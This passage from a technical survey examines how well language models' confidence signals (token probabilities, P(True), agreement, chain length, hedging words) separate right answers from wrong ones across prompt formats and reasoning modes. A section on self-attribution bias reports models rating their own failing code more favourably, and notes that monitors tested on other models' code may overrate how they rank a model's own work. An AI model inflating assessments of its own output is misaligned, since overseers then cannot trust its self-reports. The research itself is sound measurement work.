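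Ordinary training left the model's stated confidence uninformative, but its token probabilities still ranked answers fairly well on HotpotQA. The average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the RLCR model's stated confidence. On mathematics, token probabilities were less useful, and their AUROC was only 0.52.

The gains were smaller for other models. On HotpotQA, the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.58 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Qwen3-8B. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes another training method, which raised the AUROC to about 0.75 for models of several sizes that had started only slightly above 0.5.

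Damani and colleagues got their best mathematics result, an AUROC of 0.78, by first fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis. On other subjects, this version was less accurate than plain RLCR (43.8% versus 50.9%). It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy on those subjects to 49.8%, but the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

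## Prompt and answer format

Unlike post-training, the form of a question can shift confidence without changing the model. This shift can move wrong answers above right ones only if the wrong answers gain more confidence, because an equal gain for every answer would leave the ranking unchanged.

### Leaning towards "yes"

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about pictures. It is biased towards "yes", so it gives every "yes" a confidence of 0.95 and every "no" a confidence of 0.80.

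| Answer | Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.95 | 40 | 15 |
| No | 0.80 | 40 | 5 |

Confidence has only two values here, so the earlier formula for a yes-or-no signal applies:

AUROC = 0.5 + ½ × (0.50 − 0.75) = 0.375

The ranking is reversed because "yes" makes up half of the right answers but three quarters of the wrong ones. If the errors were instead 5 false "yes" answers and 15 false "no" answers, the same extra confidence in "yes" answers would give an AUROC of 0.625.

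Which errors an analyst counts matters just as much. Comparing the right answers in the table with only the false "yes" answers gives an AUROC of 0.25, while comparing them with only the false "no" answers gives 0.75.

Real signals also carry some information about correctness. If each right answer in the table had slightly higher confidence than the wrong answers of the same kind ("yes" or "no"), the AUROC would be 0.625 despite the lean. Such a signal can still rank wrong answers above right ones if most right answers are "no" and most wrong ones are "yes". For example, if 80% of right answers were "no" and 90% of wrong ones were "yes", the AUROC would be 0.28.

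Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, found this pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that answers questions about images. Singal tested it on two benchmarks: POPE, which has questions about whether an object is present in a photograph, and HallusionBench, which has harder questions about illusions, edited images and charts. The confidence signal was the entropy of the answer tokens. A false positive is a "yes" where the right answer is "no". The last two rows of the table are estimates from Singal's counts and AUROCs.

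| Comparison | POPE | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|
| False positives against all other answers | 0.392 | 0.726 |
| All wrong answers against all right ones | 0.554 | 0.602 |
| False positives against right "yes" answers | 0.492 | 0.662 |
| False positives against "no" answers | about 0.28 | about 0.77 |
| False "no" answers against right answers | about 0.7 | about 0.35 |

On POPE, the model was more confident when it answered "yes" than when it answered "no", whether or not the object was there. Its wrong "yes" answers therefore had higher confidence than most of its "no" answers, and about the same confidence as its correct "yes" answers. Its wrong "no" answers had low confidence, so including them raises the AUROC to 0.554.

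Singal attributes the better result on HallusionBench to its harder questions, which make the answer probabilities vary more. The estimates suggest that the direction of the bias also changed. On HallusionBench, wrong "yes" answers were less confident than most "no" answers, and wrong "no" answers seemed too confident.

The value of 0.392 is a reversal only when the signal is used to catch false positives alone. It is based on 34 false positives, so it is about two standard errors below 0.5. For errors of all kinds, the signal was close to chance on POPE and weakly useful on HallusionBench.

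Singal also combined the "yes" answers from both benchmarks and got an AUROC of 0.432 (confidence interval 0.386 to 0.478). That interval excludes 0.5, but neither benchmark alone shows a clear reversal among its "yes" answers. More than half of the pairs compare answers from different benchmarks, so the low value comes from mixing two kinds of question.

Recent models still have such leanings, though not all towards "yes". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten frontier models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it, then varied the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.70, towards the word "no". GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no preference for either word, but had a pull of +0.42 towards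 the affirmative verdict, even when that verdict was labeled A or B.

Changing the labels would therefore remove the leaning in some models but not in others. Huang's results show that these leanings exist, but not whether they cause confidence signals to rank wrong answers above right ones, because moral dilemmas have no answer key and Huang recorded the models' choices rather than their confidence.

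### When the correct option is missing

A multiple-choice test can create a stronger version of the same problem. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, gave 12 vision-language models 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, such as CT scans and tissue samples. They then made two new versions of each question. One added the option "None of the options is correct" and kept the correct answer. The other replaced the correct answer with that option, making it the right choice.

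Adding the option lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Removing the correct answer lowered it by 12.3 to 32.7 points, from a starting range of 34% to 47%. Fazla and colleagues report the changes in AUROC for eight signals, and adding these to the original values gives the following averages over the 12 models:

| Signal | Original | "None" added | Correct option removed | Models below 0.5 after removal |
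|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option's label | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 8 of 12 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 9 of 12 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 9 of 12 |
| Agreement | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 10 of 12 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 10 of 12 |
| Entropy of the samples' sequence probabilities | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 8 of 12 |
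| Spread of the samples' embeddings | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 12 of 12 |
| The same, with another measure of distance | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 12 of 12 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so widely spread embeddings indicate that the samples differ. The number of combinations of model and signal with an AUROC below 0.5 rose from 5 of 96 to 78 of 96 after the correct option was removed.

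Many of the 78 values are close to 0.5, but others are far too low to be due to chance. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the AUROC of the lowest token probability fell from 0.59 to 0.21. The model still answered about 18% of the questions (roughly 300) correctly, so the standard error would be only about 0.02. Molmo-7B had even lower values, down to 0.14, but it answered less than 2% of the questions correctly.

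The reversal occurs because every right answer to the changed questions is "none" and every wrong answer is one of the listed diagnoses. The AUROC therefore measures only whether a model is surer when it chooses "none" than when it names a diagnosis. Most of these models were less sure when they chose "none", so their right answers ranked lower.

On POPE, an analyst could remove the effect of the lean by comparing "yes" answers only with each other. That is impossible here, because all the answers of one kind are right and all the others are wrong.

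The largest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, was a partial exception. It was right on 31% of the changed questions, and the AUROC of its agreement rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68. The AUROC of its embedding-based signals still fell to about 0.45.

Calibration error also rose for every model and signal, by 2.5 to 38.7 percentage points. Average uncertainty rarely rose enough to match the fall in accuracy, so a program that flags uncertain answers would have missed many of the new errors.

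The models' confidence on the original questions was more useful. Fazla and colleagues took the questions that a model had first answered correctly and tested whether low confidence predicted a wrong answer after the answer options changed. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the probability of the option label predicted this with an AUROC of 0.80 when "none" was added to the options and 0.65 when it replaced the correct answer. For GPT-4.1 mini, the values were 0.77 and 0.63.

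### Reading the wrong word

P(True) also depends on the exact word whose probability a program reads. In one documented case, changing only the prompt raised P(True)'s AUROC from below 0.5 to well above it.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) examines the default P(True) in lm-polygraph, a software package for measuring uncertainty. Its prompt offers the usual choices, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the program reads the probability that the reply starts with "True".

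The three Qwen3 models tested, with reasoning switched off, almost never started that way. On TriviaQA, they usually started with a label, "(A" or "(B". On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, they usually started with a letter from A to D, often C or D, which are not choices in the true-or-false question. The prompt had quoted the original question along with its instruction to answer with a letter, and the models followed that instruction instead.

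The words "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 0.00000005 on TriviaQA. The program still produced a score from this tiny remainder. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three models, with 500 questions from each benchmark:

| Prompt and score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, probability of "True" | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| Quoted answer instruction deleted, probability of "True" | 0.587 | 0.731 |
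| Default prompt, "True" relative to "False" | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| Default prompt, label A relative to label B | 0.563 | 0.857 |
| Start of the reply supplied, label A relative to label B | 0.632 | 0.868 |

The default score's average AUROC on TriviaQA is slightly but reliably below 0.5, with a confidence interval of 0.448 to 0.497. This below-chance result comes mainly from the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, which had an AUROC of 0.185 (0.147 to 0.226). The other two models averaged about 0.62. Deleting one instruction from the prompt, with no change to the scoring, raised the average AUROC to 0.731.

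Qwen3-4B could still judge its answers, because comparing "True" with "False" in the unchanged prompt gave the three models an average of 0.860. A plausible reason for the reversal is that a surer model puts more of its probability on the label and leaves less for every other word, including "True". For example, the probabilities of "True" and "False" might be 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹² for a right answer, and 10⁻⁷ each for a wrong one. The raw probability of "True" is then 100 times higher for the wrong answer, but its share of the two words' combined probability is 0.5, against 0.999 for the right answer. The same kind of rescaling improved Xie and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 4B, and the explanation may be similar.

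The problem could affect other studies, since lm-polygraph uses P(True) in 23 of its 30 ready-made configurations. On four models from other families, "True" and "False" together also held less than half of the probability on every question. Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probability of the allowed answers at the position where the program reads them, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. A low total means that the model is about to write something else, though the score can still be useful, as the value of 0.860 shows.

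### Ordinary rewording

Most changes of wording have much smaller effects and do not interfere with the scoring in this way. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer et al., 2026) tested ten confidence signals on 11 models with ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". It compared confidence only where the model's answer kept the same meaning.

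On SciQ and the trivia benchmark PopQA, stated confidence varied across the wordings with an average standard deviation of only 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 for P(True). Both signals' average AUROCs were above chance, at 0.64 and 0.66 for stated confidence and 0.73 and 0.80 for P(True).

A confidence signal that always returned 0.9 would be perfectly stable but could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Xia and colleagues therefore also measured how much more confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The extra difference was 0.18 to 0.25 for P(True), but only 0.03 to 0.07 for stated confidence. Stated confidence is thus stable partly because it changes little even when the meaning of the answer changes.

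Xia and colleagues did not report the AUROC for each wording, so the averages could hide a reversal in a single model. When Meyer and colleagues reworded their confidence question, the AUROCs stayed far above 0.5. No published test seems to show that an ordinary paraphrase reliably moves a signal's AUROC across 0.5.

A signal with an AUROC near 0.5 could easily cross 0.5, but the change would mean little. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.4975 (interval 0.4938 to 0.5012) for the confidence a model stated when asked once about each tissue image. Slightly different wording might give 0.503, and the signal would be just as uninformative.

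Earlier messages in a conversation can have a larger effect than a paraphrase. In *Not One Belief*, an attempt at persuasion made stated confidence a better guide than the likelihood of the answer, though every signal stayed above 0.5. The calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, while that of the likelihood rose from 0.23 to 0.41. But stated confidence was about 0.3 below accuracy both before and after the persuasion, so it was still not well calibrated.

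### Whose answer it appears to be

Chat models read a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as coming from the user or the assistant. The markers and layout are called the *chat template*. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measures how much this format contributes to overconfidence. The study used six models with downloadable weights, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and compared three versions of each on MMLU. These are the averages:

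| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, without the chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, with the chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Most of the increase in calibration error came from the tuning, and the template added a little more.

The researchers then placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and asked how likely it was to be correct. All six models were more confident in the answer when it was in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for confidence expressed in words. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

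The proposed fix is to present the model's answer as user input before asking for its confidence. This lowered the average calibration error by 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for stated percentages and 0.26 for confidence in words, but the models were still overconfident. Their confidence in the four options of one question should add up to 100%, but it totaled 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the answer was in the user's turn, and 198% to 315% when it was in the assistant's turn.

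These results show better calibration, but the study did not measure AUROC. If the assistant's turn added 16 points of confidence to every answer, moving the answers to the user's turn would not change their ranking. The added points would matter if a program compared a model's own answers with answers from elsewhere. For example, a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.60 would get 0.76 in the assistant's turn and rank above another model's right answer at 0.70.

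Placing an answer in the assistant's turn probably did not raise confidence by the same amount for every answer. Some wrong answers had a confidence near 0 in the user's turn and up to 60% in the assistant's, which suggests the ranking also got worse. But the researchers inserted each of the four options, so most of the answers in the assistant's turn were ones the model would not have chosen.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, did measure the ranking, using code that the models had really written. The models wrote fixes for software problems and rated the correctness of each fix on a scale up to 10, and the researchers ran tests to see which fixes worked. The AUROC of the ratings depended on where the fix appeared:

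| Position of the fix | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In the user's turn of a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In an earlier assistant turn | 0.92 |
| In the same turn as the rating | 0.89 |

In this test, presenting the work as user input improved both the ranking and the confidence level. When the model rated its own code in the assistant's turn, its ratings rose more for failing fixes than for working ones, but this weakened the ranking far too little to reverse it.

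The effect nearly disappeared when one model rated another's code. Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.99 on fixes by GPT-5, even when they appeared in the assistant's turn. A developer who tests a monitor only on another model's code could therefore overestimate how well the monitor will rank its own code.

In a related test on insecure code, Khullar and colleagues changed only the stated author, and a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Just asking a model to treat its answer as someone else's is therefore unlikely to work as well as moving the answer to the user's turn.

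## Reasoning before the answer

Asking a model to reason before it answers is also a change of format, but it has much larger effects than changing the wording or labels. The model writes a *chain of thought*, which can run to thousands of tokens, then chooses its answer with that text in its context. Developers train reasoning models to do this by default. The chain usually improves accuracy, but it also changes what the probability of the answer means.

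### What the answer's probability measures after a chain

Let x be the question, z a chain and a an answer. The overall probability that the model gives answer a is an average over all the chains it might write:

P(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(a | x, z)

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains on some question lead to a wrong answer and 40% to the right one, and the answer at the end of each chain has a probability of 0.99. Overall, the wrong answer has a probability of about 0.6 and the right one about 0.4. But a program that reads the answer token's probability after a single chain gets 0.99 in both cases, because it measures P(a | x, z), the probability of answer a given question x and that particular chain z. The model's uncertainty is in which chain it writes, and measuring it requires repeated samples, each with a new chain.

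Reasoning models often reach their final answer well before they finish reasoning. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 26B often settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of the reasoning chain, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. In *Oops, Wait* (2026), Hwang, Heo and colleagues cut chains off at successive points and asked for the answer. The probability of the correct answer often jumped suddenly instead of climbing steadily.

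Kumaran measured how much of the variation in the answer's probability was associated with correctness. On SimpleQA, the share was 13% for GPT-4o and 14% for Qwen 3 235B without reasoning. For reasoning models, the median share was 0.6%. This fits Bahuguna's finding that the answer letter had a probability near 1 even in samples that disagreed with the majority.

If the reasoning settles the answer before the model states it, that explains why a confidence signal would lose its information and its AUROC would drift towards 0.5. For the AUROC to fall below 0.5, chains of reasoning that lead to wrong answers must also commit to them more firmly than chains that lead to right answers.

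In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on the more than 15,000 questions in MMLU, asking once for the answer alone and once for the model to think step by step. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option for all seven models, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones.

Right answers generally still had the higher confidence, so this is not evidence of a reversal. Wrong answers also start lower, so they have more room to rise. For example, if reasoning raises the average confidence from 0.85 to 0.97 for right answers and from 0.60 to 0.88 for wrong ones, the wrong answers gain more than twice as much but remain lower. In log-odds, the right answers gain slightly more (1.74 against 1.59).

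The effect on calibration is clearer. With reasoning, calibration error rose for five of the seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B (from 0.11 to 0.28), but fell for GPT-4o (from 0.13 to 0.11). Fu and colleagues also looked only at questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, so its accuracy could not change. On these questions the error rose for all seven models, which means that reasoning had raised their confidence without improving their answers. In one example about the symptoms of anaphylaxis, the reasoning gave no support for the option the model chose, which happened to be right. The model's confidence in that option was still about 10 percentage points higher than without reasoning.

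Reasoning before answering can improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 cases. The researchers attribute this to exploring alternatives and backtracking. A model that states its confidence after reasoning this way can take into account the doubts it has written down, even when it gives its final answer token a probability close to 1.

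### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in their training, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of the reasoning chain. Althoubi (2026) avoided this problem in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* by using Qwen3, which can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights. The study covers eight models, counting each Qwen3 mode separately: Qwen3 8B and 32B in both modes, two Olmo 3 reasoning models, and two Gemma 3 models without reasoning. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, eight times per problem, for a total of 74,944 samples.

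Althoubi measured how similar a model's errors are with the *collision index*, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong samples, and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a. Suppose that without reasoning, six of eight samples are wrong, with the answers 12, 12, 12, 15, 18 and 20. The index is (3 × 2)/(6 × 5) = 0.2. With reasoning, only four samples are wrong, with the answers 12, 12, 12 and 15. The model makes fewer errors, but they are more alike, so the index rises to (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 0.5.

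| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in 1,000 tries, but they are not fully independent because they come from only two sets of weights. The individual differences are noisy, and four of the ten confidence intervals include zero.

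The selection of problems could also have affected the result, because a model makes fewer errors when it reasons, and the remaining errors may come from harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems.

More uniform errors are harder to detect from disagreement between samples, as Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors show. Agreement did become a slightly weaker signal with reasoning on:

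| Model and test | AUROC of agreement, reasoning off | AUROC of agreement, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| 8B, other four benchmarks | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| 32B, other four benchmarks | 0.893 | 0.830 |

Even if chain-of-thought reasoning harms the calibration of agreement, as the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues allows, the ranking here is still far from reversed. The drop was also uneven, since agreement was better without reasoning on only three of the five benchmarks.

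Reasoning had a second effect that largely offset the first. It reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right from 37% to 14% on average, leaving fewer problems on which similar errors could make the vote wrong. On MATH-500, majority voting closed about a quarter of the gap to 100% accuracy, both for models with reasoning and for models without it. The gain was smaller with reasoning (1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 without) because those models started closer to 100%.

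### A change of sign in a joint fit

Althoubi also reports that one signal changed direction. For each model, the study fitted a linear combination of six signals to predict correctness on MATH-500. The signals were agreement, the log-probability of the answer, the entropy of the answer tokens, the length of the output, the number of hedging expressions and a probe of the model's internal state. These are the coefficients for the log-probability of the answer:

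| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +0.129 | −0.176 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.080 | −0.379 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.298 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.211 | – |
| Olmo 3 7B | – | −0.101 |
| Olmo 3 32B | – | −0.249 |

For Qwen3 8B, the coefficient was positive with reasoning off and negative with it on. Althoubi concludes that, with reasoning on, higher confidence in the answer token predicts a wrong answer, because that confidence reflects how firmly the reasoning had settled on an answer. For Qwen3 32B, the coefficient was negative in both modes, so Althoubi claims a reversal only for the 8B model.

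However, a coefficient in a joint fit is not the same as a stand-alone AUROC. It shows how the prediction changes with one signal when the other five stay fixed, and it can be negative for a signal that works correctly by itself. With two standardised signals, log-probability L and agreement A, the least-squares coefficient of L for predicting correctness Y is

b = (r(L,Y) − r(A,Y) · r(L,A)) / (1 − r(L,A)²)

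where r is the correlation between two quantities. Suppose log-probability has a correlation of 0.3 with correctness, agreement has one of 0.6, and the two signals have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. Then b = (0.3 − 0.42)/0.51, or about −0.24. Log-probability is higher for right answers on average, but gets a negative coefficient because agreement already supplies the same information and more.

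Agreement had the largest coefficient in all of Althoubi's fits. For Qwen3 8B, that coefficient was 1.943 with reasoning off and 1.018 with reasoning on. The relationships among the signals therefore changed between the modes, which could change the sign of the log-probability coefficient even if log-probability's own AUROC stayed above 0.5.

The fit was also based on few errors. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B made two or more errors on only 25 of the 500 problems, and the coefficients have no confidence intervals. The change of sign does not establish a reversal, but it is a good reason to compute the AUROC of the answer's log-probability by itself in both modes.

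Althoubi reported stand-alone AUROCs for a related signal, the entropy of the answer tokens. Switching reasoning on changed the average AUROC over the five benchmarks from 0.580 to 0.542 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.517 to 0.521 for Qwen3 32B. The only averages below 0.5 were 0.453 and 0.458, for the two Gemma models, which did not use reasoning. So these results give little support to the idea that reasoning reverses signals taken from the answer token.

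The benchmark mattered much more than the mode. For Olmo 3 32B, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME, another set of mathematics problems. The low value is uncertain because the model got only about 150 of its 4,000 MATH-500 samples wrong, and with eight samples per problem, these could come from as few as 20 problems. The standard error could then be about 0.07, which would put 0.389 less than two standard errors below 0.5.

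Entropy over the eight sampled answers was far more stable. Its AUROC averaged between 0.828 and 0.879 for every model and never fell below 0.599 on any benchmark. Unlike token entropy, answer entropy also reflects differences between chains.

### Lucky guesses, weighted votes and thresholds

A low AUROC on a multiple-choice test can also come from lucky guesses, which no signal can distinguish from unlucky ones. Althoubi estimates how much they matter. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, with a chance c of guessing correctly. Its accuracy is

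a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c)/(1 − c)

A perfect signal would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but lucky guesses would beat wrong answers only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

ceiling = K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a

On GPQA Diamond, Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 0.386, excluding responses that matched none of the options. With c = 0.25, this gives K = 0.181, so 53% of the right answers were lucky guesses and the ceiling on AUROC is 0.735. The AUROC of agreement was 0.605, which looks less poor when compared with 0.735 than with 1.

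All 16 values that Althoubi checked were below their ceilings. But those ceilings depend on the assumption of random guessing. If a model's errors come from false beliefs, fewer of its right answers are lucky guesses and the true ceiling is higher. Lucky guesses can only pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so they cannot explain an AUROC below 0.5.

Althoubi gave more confident samples more weight in the vote on each problem's answer, but this did not significantly improve on plain majority voting in any of 280 tests, after correcting for the number of tests. The tests covered every combination of eight models, five benchmarks and seven weighting methods, one based on each of the six signals and one on their fitted combination.

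The confidence-weighted vote gave the same result as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases. If five samples give one answer and three give another, the three win only if their average weight is more than 5/3 that of the five, and confidence scores rarely differ that much after a chain of reasoning. Where the two votes differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so any benefit was too small to detect.

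The fitted combination ranked answers no better than agreement alone on the four benchmarks not used to fit it, with an average difference of −0.0003. Its confidence values also transferred poorly between model families. When fitted on Gemma 3 and applied to Olmo 3, it had an AUROC of 0.837, close to the 0.870 of a combination fitted on Olmo 3, but its calibration error was 0.343 instead of 0.097. A confidence threshold chosen for one family can therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the ranking is nearly as good.

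### The length of the chain

The length of the reasoning chain is a possible confidence signal, with a shorter chain counting as more confident. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested it on six reasoning models and ten datasets in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*. On average, its AUROC was within 0.02 to 0.03 of that of stated confidence. For OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC of chain length ranged from 0.616 to 0.810. Putting the two signals on the same scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 tests of the larger models.

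Devic and colleagues found that length was much less useful in the models that these reasoning models were built from. They conclude that reasoning training changes the relationship between length and accuracy, and they tested two other explanations. One is question difficulty, since harder questions need longer chains, but length still ranked answers better than chance among mathematics problems that GPT-4o judged to be similarly difficult.

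Reinforcement learning can make response length a better predictor of correctness even when the algorithm has no built-in length bias. GRPO, a common algorithm, has such a bias because it divides the reward or penalty for a response by its length. A wrong response therefore receives a smaller penalty per token if it is longer, and a right one receives more credit per token if it is shorter. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and with a version that omits this division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 without the division. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.618 to 0.559 with GRPO and to 0.569 without the division.

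Before this training, length had an AUROC of 0.434 on the factual questions of NonambigQA, so longer responses were more often right. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 0.477, which weakened this apparent reversal, and training without the division raised it to 0.516, which removed it. However, the reversal is based on one low value among ten datasets and would need a second test.

Althoubi disagrees that length becomes a strong signal only through reasoning training. On MATH-500, length had AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 across all eight models, and the average was nearly the same with reasoning (0.872) as without it (0.878). The highest value came from Gemma 3 27B, which is not a reasoning model. Althoubi attributes differences in the signal's strength to the kind of answer. Across models and benchmarks, length had AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, where responses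 vary greatly in length, and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

The two findings are compatible because reasoning training can make length more informative on questions that a model would otherwise answer briefly, while mathematics solutions vary in length even without such training. The usefulness of length also depends on the test. For every model, the AUROC of length was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks combined than on MATH-500.

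Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, measured how much other signals depend on response length, using three recent reasoning models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral) and four benchmarks. Length alone had an average AUROC of 0.686, slightly above the 0.678 of semantic entropy. They then sorted the responses into ten groups by length and compared only responses in the same group. The AUROC of length fell to 0.524, because lengths within a group barely differ, while that of semantic entropy fell only to 0.660. The AUROC of a signal that estimates uncertainty by slightly perturbing the model's weights fell much more, from 0.696 to 0.602.

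Braun and colleagues tested whether length alone changes the signals by lengthening a chain without adding information. They gave Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as "What color is snow?", and filled the space for reasoning with "1, 2, 3, …", up to 20,000 tokens. They checked that the model's preferred answer stayed the same at every length, so its correctness could not change.

As in the earlier filler-token example, signals that sum uncertainty over the tokens made the longer outputs look less confident, while signals that average it generally made them look more confident. Counting is far more predictable than real reasoning, so the effect is probably smaller in normal use. But a reasoning chain that repeats itself after reaching a wrong answer could raise an averaged confidence score in the same way.

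An average also hides where in the chain the uncertainty occurs. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict correctness from features such as how fast uncertainty falls along the chain. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.491 for a standard confidence score averaged over the tokens. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly before right answers than before wrong ones. Unlike the averaged score, this method needs graded examples for training.

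### Words of doubt

Reasoning chains often contain expressions such as "maybe" and "wait", and counting them seems a natural measure of doubt. Devic and colleagues counted how often chains used the 50 tokens at which the model's next-token uncertainty was highest, many of which were such expressions. For OpenThinker2-32B, this count had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for chain length. But the count and chain length were strongly correlated, typically above 0.8.

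Althoubi argues that such counts mostly measure length. For Qwen3 8B on MATH-500, the number of hedging expressions had an AUROC of 0.807, with fewer hedges treated as higher confidence. Removing the part of the count that length could predict lowered the AUROC to 0.474. Dividing the count by length instead gave 0.611, so the hedges may carry some information beyond length.

Correcting for length can also make an AUROC artificially low, as subtracting token probability did with Kumaran's nearly constant confidence ratings. For Gemma 3 12B, the length correction lowered the AUROC of hedging from 0.467 to 0.148. If most of the model's responses contain no hedges, the corrected score mainly ranks them by length in the wrong direction. Length had an AUROC of about 0.89 for this model, so reversing that ranking would give about 0.11.

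Other studies suggest that the link between words of doubt and wrong answers is not only due to length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) measured hedges per 1,000 characters and, after controlling for length, found them more frequent in wrong answers on one reasoning task (p = 0.0007), but not significantly so on another. Hwang and colleagues measured how likely each word was to start a new paragraph, a probability that doesn't automatically grow with length. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, "Wait" had an average probability of 26% in wrong chains and 15% in right ones.

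The meaning of a word like "wait" also depends on what follows it, since it can introduce a correction or a needless second check. *SELFDOUBT* therefore compares the amount of hedging with the amount of explicit self-checking.

A word count produced one of the clearest reversals in reasoning models. As a control for their method, Braun and colleagues counted the distinct words in each reasoning chain that appeared on lists of uncertainty and certainty terms. One score was the number of uncertainty words, and the other was that number minus the number of certainty words. A higher score was supposed to mean less confidence.

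| Model | Uncertainty words only | Uncertainty minus certainty words | The same difference, similar lengths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.559 | 0.359 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.604 | 0.331 | 0.416 |
| Magistral | 0.634 | 0.423 | 0.493 |

Chains with more certainty words relative to uncertainty words were more often wrong. Each model answered nearly 4,000 questions, so the standard error is about 0.01 and chance cannot explain these values. Length probably explains part of the reversal, because wrong chains tend to be longer and longer chains have room for more certainty words. Among chains of similar length, Magistral's value rose close to 0.5, but the other two models' values stayed clearly below it.

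## What a reversed signal does to a monitor

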